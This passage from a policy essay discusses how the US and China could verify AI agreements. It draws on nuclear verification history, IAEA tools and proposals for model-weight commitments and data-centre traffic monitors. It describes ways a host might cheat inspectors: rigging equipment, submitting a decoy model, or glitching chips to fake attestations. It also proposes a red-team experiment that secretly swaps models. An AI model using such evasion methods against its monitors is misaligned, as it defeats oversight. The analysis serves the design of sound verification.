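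Suppose the host supplies ten identical modules. The inspector picks three at random to take apart, then picks one of the other seven for the measurement. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will find out, assuming that a thorough examination always reveals the trick. If the host has rigged only one, that module has a 10 per cent chance of being used in the measurement. The host's best plan is to rig two, but this gives only a 13 per cent chance of getting a rigged module into the measurement undetected, and a 53 per cent chance that the inspector finds one.

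The same procedure would suit a network tap or the computer that runs an inspection program.

### Rehearsing without the real secret

In June 2009 the two countries tested the device in Norway. They swapped roles, so the Norwegians played the hosts with nuclear weapons and the British played the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Since the mock weapon contained no secrets, nobody could give any away by mistake. A model with public weights could serve the same purpose in a trial of AI verification.

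The device correctly showed green all four times the inspectors used it. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts' staff, which gave them a chance to take measurements unsupervised. The hosts had supplied the equipment, and the inspectors didn't check it for tampering during the exercise. Even so, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

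*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, suggests a reason to be wary of that result. It distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence, and warns that people who get to know each other may mistake one for the other. In a second exercise in 2010, the British hosts had instructions to put security first and only respond to requests. The Norwegian inspectors left without a clear picture of the building or what went on there.

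A British–American exercise in 2010 and 2011 ran into confusion and friction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that confidence in verification could be "easily disrupted". A pilot of AI verification should therefore include at least one round with an unhelpful host.

By 2015 the information barrier could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The developers had written its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. But after eight years it was still a research tool that would have been difficult to use in a real inspection.

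A green light showed that the container held the declared type of material, but not that the material came from a real warhead. A host could present a fake warhead containing the right plutonium, let the inspectors watch its dismantling, and keep the real one. This problem, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialization problem", remained unsolved.

In the data centre example, a commitment to the weights can show that the running model is the one that was tested, but not that the company submitted its most capable model for testing. A company that kept a more dangerous model elsewhere would be much like the host with the fake warhead.

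### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared nuclear arms control in detail with verifying rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips. Baker concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying such rules would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable methods for inspecting chips without exposing secrets, and would need to set up a limited verification system early, with the authority to expand it later.

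Nuclear history supports starting small. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. However, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their inspections. This failure led governments to strengthen the system. A small AI agreement might improve in the same way, but a clean report on declared data centres would not be evidence about hidden ones.

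Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems, which had detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were at most a few such attempts. If there were three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, by the same reasoning that applies to a model's clean test results. The record also leaves out any violations that nobody detected.

A more recent study, Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the agency's tools one by one and discusses three in detail:

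| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information on nuclear activities | Database of model releases, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports from states | Extra reports from companies on computing use, incidents and audits | Medium |
| Full list of nuclear material at a site | Full list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

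The ratings depend more on authority than on technology. Listing the chips in a building isn't technically difficult, but someone needs the power to demand the list. Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, so it would be a good first contribution from a country with few hardware engineers. The database wouldn't show which model a data centre was running. Krawec notes that the IAEA's strength comes from comparing states' reports, inspectors' findings and public information, and the same approach seems right for AI.

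The most important difference is that software is easy to copy. An inspector can weigh a store of plutonium and discover that a kilogram is missing, but copying a model's weights doesn't change the original file. Accounting can therefore work for chips, but not for models. Plutonium and uranium are also rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Nuclear tests send signals across borders, so Norway could monitor Soviet tests without Soviet permission, but no comparable signal shows from abroad which model a data centre is running.

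Private companies hold most of the secrets in AI. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments could let each other's scientists onto their nuclear test sites because they owned the sites and the bombs. A government that wants to run a similar experiment on a leading AI model has to persuade or compel a company first. The difference is one of degree, since nuclear inspections also had to protect commercial secrets, but it means companies need to help plan the research.

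AI also changes much faster. Seismologists could spend 20 years on their system because an explosion shakes the ground in the same way every time, but a test for an AI model may be out of date within months. The technology for seismic monitoring did change, from telex lines that carried 80 bits a second to a network that now handles 36 gigabytes a day, but the basic design from 1978, with stations, shared data and central processing, survived. Governments working on AI could likewise agree on the parts that change slowly, such as the format of commitments and the rules for choosing random samples, and expect to replace the tests many times.

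## Can the United States and China share verification research?

The United States and China could probably share research on statistics, cryptographic proofs and simple monitoring devices, but not on the security of advanced chips. They would need to protect sensitive technology while working together, as American and Soviet teams did in 1988 when they measured each other's nuclear explosions without learning how the other side's bombs worked. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI risks and to tell each other about incidents, but public accounts of those agreements don't mention verification.

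Allies keep secrets from each other too, but they have less reason to exploit what they learn. If Britain found a way past a network tap that it shared with Norway, Norway could expect to hear about it. If the United States and China shared a tap, officials in each country would have to assume that the other might keep such a discovery secret and use it.

### What each side could lose

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival:

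- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead.
- It could reveal other secrets. For example, a study of how AI might attack a power grid needs details of the grid's weak points.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four fields of research:

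| Field | Main worries | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Secrets about hardware, and hidden backdoors | Easier to share |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | One side shaping the rules to suit itself | Easier to share |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Misuse of the computing power, and backdoors | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Techniques that also improve a model, and security secrets | Harder to share |

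Evaluation research is less suitable for sharing than verification research, partly because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling early language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the same instruction into products. A rival could use a new technique like this immediately.

Verification is safer because it usually checks something that one side has already said. Inspectors who check a developer's claim that it used a particular dataset can get a simple yes or no, while inspectors who try to find out what data a model was trained on may learn a great deal more. The two sides can also limit in advance what a check reveals. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, let each other fly unarmed planes over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

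Working together also has an advantage specific to verification, because a government is more likely to trust a method if its own engineers helped develop it, starting with the lowest-level parts.

Bucknall and colleagues find that verification is a relatively safe subject for rivals. They compare only the risks of the four fields and leave the benefits for later research, so their finding doesn't show that verification is the most useful subject. Verification also covers very different kinds of work, and the finding fits some better than others.

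### Why chip security is different

Suppose American and Chinese engineers want to stop anyone from faking a chip's attestation, its signed report on the software it is running. One kind of attack briefly disturbs the chip's power supply so that the chip skips a security check. To defend against this, the engineers need to know which circuits are vulnerable and how the chip detects a disturbance. Engineers who learned this about the other country's chip would also know where to attack it.

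The damage would extend beyond verification. Cloud companies use the same protections to keep customers' data secret, and AI companies can use them to protect their weights. A weakness that the engineers found while working on an arms-control tool could help a spy steal a model.

Bucknall and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that hardware methods could require deep knowledge of existing chips and that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its vulnerabilities. One solution they mention is equipment that works independently of the AI chip's design. The device that hashes all traffic in and out of a data centre is close to this. A flaw in the device may let a cheat get past it, but wouldn't reveal how to break into an AI chip.

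That suggests rivals can work from the same design when a flaw in it wouldn't matter outside verification. When a flaw would matter elsewhere, each side should study the problem alone and share only the requirements, such as how strong an attack the chip must withstand.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post about the traffic device, reaches a similar conclusion based on concern about backdoors. It argues that adversaries probably can't produce a chip both sides trust, but can agree to physical inspection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This should catch careless mistakes and some planted ones. It gives less assurance against an intelligence agency, which can outbid any reward and doesn't need the money.

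In late 2026, American companies told Washington about secret weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so a Chinese engineer might also reasonably wonder whether the US government can forge some of the codes that a joint device would rely on.

The two sides could respond by using two hash functions, one chosen by each country, and having the device compute both codes for every message. Anyone trying to swap a message later would need a replacement that matched both codes, so the record would be safe from tampering as long as either function was sound. But a weakness in either function might help someone work out the original message, so each government should examine both.

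### What Chinese and Western researchers have proposed

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. Some American and Chinese researchers now work together on verification.

On 24 November 2026, five days after the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. It examines how to turn broad aims into checkable claims, then discusses three complementary approaches. The examples in the table apply these approaches to the data centre from earlier sections.

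| Approach | How it might help to check which model is running |
|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors or auditors watch the agreed tests and later visit the site |
| Proof-based | The company proves that the tested weights produced a sample of answers |
| Infrastructure-based | Equipment in the data centre records traffic that the company can't later deny |

Shih and colleagues also discuss how to advance research and development that both countries trust, but they don't claim to have a finished plan. Some of the mechanisms are much more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both sides accept will take further research, testing, and discussion with governments and companies.

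Each country would probably trust shared research only if it could see the whole design, build or examine its own copy of any device, publish its findings freely, and leave the project without losing access to the work. These conditions don't require friendly relations, but they rule out a project in which one side supplies a device the other can't inspect.

Chinese and Western authors agreed on a common text, which is encouraging. But the text isn't quite independent support for the 2025 analysis, because Siddiqui and Mindermann helped write both papers.

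Other Chinese researchers have made similar arguments. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, calls for tests that third parties can repeat, records that show any tampering, and cryptographic proofs that keep a model's weights and data secret. These ideas would be familiar to any Western specialist in verification, but they are researchers' views and don't commit the Chinese government.

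### What the governments have agreed

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president. The leaders revived the subject at three summits in 2026:

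- *Beijing, May.* China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. By July Washington had issued no matching statement.
- *Washington, September.* The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to create a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)
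- *Shenzhen, 19 November.* President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they did not define "minimum".

After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be extremely hard to verify. Proof of which model was running wouldn't show who gave an order, and neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors into its military command centres.

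It isn't clear whether the planned November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue. But on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese-language opinion article, still described the next round as due that month. No public report seems to confirm a separate meeting, or to show that either side raised verification in Shenzhen.

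Verification wasn't on the expected agenda either. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian, listed three likely subjects: a common way to grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and broader participation in AI governance. Bessent expected a more technical discussion, saying in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

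Even this modest agenda leads towards verification. The Chinese commentary says the reporting rules should specify what happens when a country fails to report an incident. But the other country first has to discover the unreported incident. The two sides also need a common definition of a serious risk before they can check any promise to avoid one.

The two countries could start small, and with few resources, by using the incident channel. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could send Beijing a cryptographic commitment to the company's logs along with its first warning. If the two sides later agreed to examine part of the logs, Beijing could check that nobody had changed them since the warning, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

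### Signals that point in different directions

At the UN in September, Trump dismissed global control over AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Within days he agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel with Xi. The American government therefore seems to object much more to an international authority than to a direct arrangement with China.

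But Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Three days before that summit, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China has been warmer in public, calling its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). That falls far short of agreeing to inspections, and neither government has said whether it would allow the other's monitoring equipment in its data centres.

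Even if both leaders wanted joint research, it isn't obvious whom they would put in charge. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test advanced models, but it can't control their release. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff, and the Treasury has done little work on AI. In China, several ministries and a network of technical institutes have some responsibility for AI, but no body has clear authority to evaluate advanced models.

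The Department of Energy is a possible American partner. Its nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Scientists from nuclear weapons laboratories also took part in the 1988 measurements, so these institutions have experience working beside a rival without giving away secrets. Chinese officials might object to the department because of that experience.

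### Three ways to organise the research

The two countries could divide the work in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | What it needs from the two governments | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country works alone and publishes its designs | Permission to publish | Can start immediately | The tools may not fit together |
| The two run a joint experiment on neutral ground | A political decision, staff and equipment | Both see the same measurements | Each can hide its best attack |
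| Other countries build the tools | Willingness to try them | Avoids direct contact | Neither may trust the builder |

*Parallel work with open designs* is the easiest to imagine in 2026. Each country would fund its own engineers and publish designs, formats and results, and the other could copy a good idea or try to defeat it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a limited exchange of this sort on tests for dangerous abilities, through the government dialogue and, on less sensitive subjects, unofficial meetings of experts.

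Publishing a safety design has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. The traffic device might meet the same condition, since it can use fairly ordinary parts, but a secure AI chip wouldn't.

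Parallel work duplicates some effort, but rivals would need separate copies of any important device anyway. Incompatible formats are a more serious danger, though agreeing on a format early would take little effort and reveal almost nothing.

*A joint experiment* would produce better evidence. It could work like this:

1. Each country brings its own copy of the monitoring equipment to a site in a third country.
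2. The site runs a model with public weights on a single rack, so there are no valuable secrets to steal.
3. The host secretly replaces the model in some runs or starts an undeclared job.
4. The two teams record what they detect without seeing each other's answers.
5. They publish both sets of results, including the false alarms.

If the host replaced the model 60 times and a team detected every replacement, the team could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about one in 20 replacements of that kind. The team would also need many runs without a replacement to measure its false alarm rate.

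American export rules need not prevent such an experiment. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that NVIDIA's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. A verification pilot run by the British company Amodo already uses a rack of H200s. The teams should also test a Chinese chip, because an agreement would have to cover both countries' equipment.

A single rack also has too little computing power to train an advanced model, which limits one danger of shared infrastructure. It would hold far fewer secrets than the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

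The experiment couldn't show whether either side had told everything it knew. If a Chinese or American engineer noticed a way to defeat the equipment, their government might order them to say nothing. So each country would also have to run its own attacks on the equipment at home. A summit that went badly could also end the project, much as a change of president ended the Geneva channel.

*Work by other countries* would keep the research going during such a break. Some have their own reasons to do this work. President Macron of France told the UN that countries must be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification capacity together. It also recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

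Fewer countries are neutral between the United States and China than it may seem. Britain, Singapore, Japan and South Korea all test AI models, but they have also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on sensitive technologies, so Chinese officials may see a tool from any of them as American. A country outside that group, such as Norway, might be more acceptable to China. But it would probably still buy its AI chips from an American company, and it would be an obvious target for both American and Chinese spies.

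The United States and China will each want to examine any verification device themselves, no matter who builds it. Third countries can save them design work and offer a place to meet, but their assurances can't replace those examinations. The most realistic plan is probably for the two countries to work separately on open designs while a third country drafts the common format and prepares a site. The joint experiment could follow when relations allow it.

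### Should the research wait for political will?

A sceptic could say that shared verification research doesn't matter until the two governments want an agreement. The American president opposes strong regulation, both countries are racing to build more capable AI, and the leaders haven't defined their "minimum guardrails". On this view, engineers would spend years building tools to verify an agreement that is never made, and politicians could cite the research as a reason to delay a decision.

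The usual reply is that governments may not want an agreement partly because they can't verify one. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* gives the example of an interviewer asking Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. Better verification would remove one reason for refusing to pause, though it wouldn't settle the question.

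War on the Rocks draws the same lesson from the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground explosions. Later events also support the sceptic to some extent, because better seismology helped make a complete ban possible but couldn't make governments ratify one.

Starting the research early makes it more likely that verification tools will be ready when governments want them. Suppose a serious AI accident makes both governments willing to accept limits, but only for 18 months. If the tools take three years to develop, research that begins after the accident will finish too late. The joint measurements of 1988 were quicker to arrange, but the instruments already existed.

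Governments can begin with research that would be useful even without a treaty, and they shouldn't spend heavily on equipment that only a treaty would make useful. A regulator could use a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights to check a domestic company, and a customer could use a proof of inference to check that it is getting the model it paid for. American officials already want better ways to locate exported chips. If Washington and Beijing later reached an agreement, they would be adapting tools that people had used, and tried to cheat, for several years.
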